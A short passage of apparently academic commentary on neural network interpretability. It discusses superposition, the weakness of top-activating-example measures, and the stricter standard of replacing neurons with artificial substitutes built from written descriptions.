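In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found combinations of neurons in an image network that were easier to interpret than single neurons. They applied the same method to three sets of recordings from the visual systems of brains and report that their conclusions "largely transfer", which they take as a sign that brains may also use superposition. They measured interpretability by how similar the images that most activated a neuron or combination were to one another, so the measure has the usual weakness of top-activating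 examples.

Jonas and Kording also discuss a stricter standard for understanding a part, which is to describe it accurately enough that an artificial replacement would work in its place. The hand-set curve detectors in *Zoom In* nearly meet this standard for one family of neurons. Tigges and colleagues applied a similar test when they simulated single neurons from written descriptions. Replacing many neurons at once would directly test whether understanding the parts adds up to understanding the whole, because small errors in the individual descriptions could together stop the model from working.
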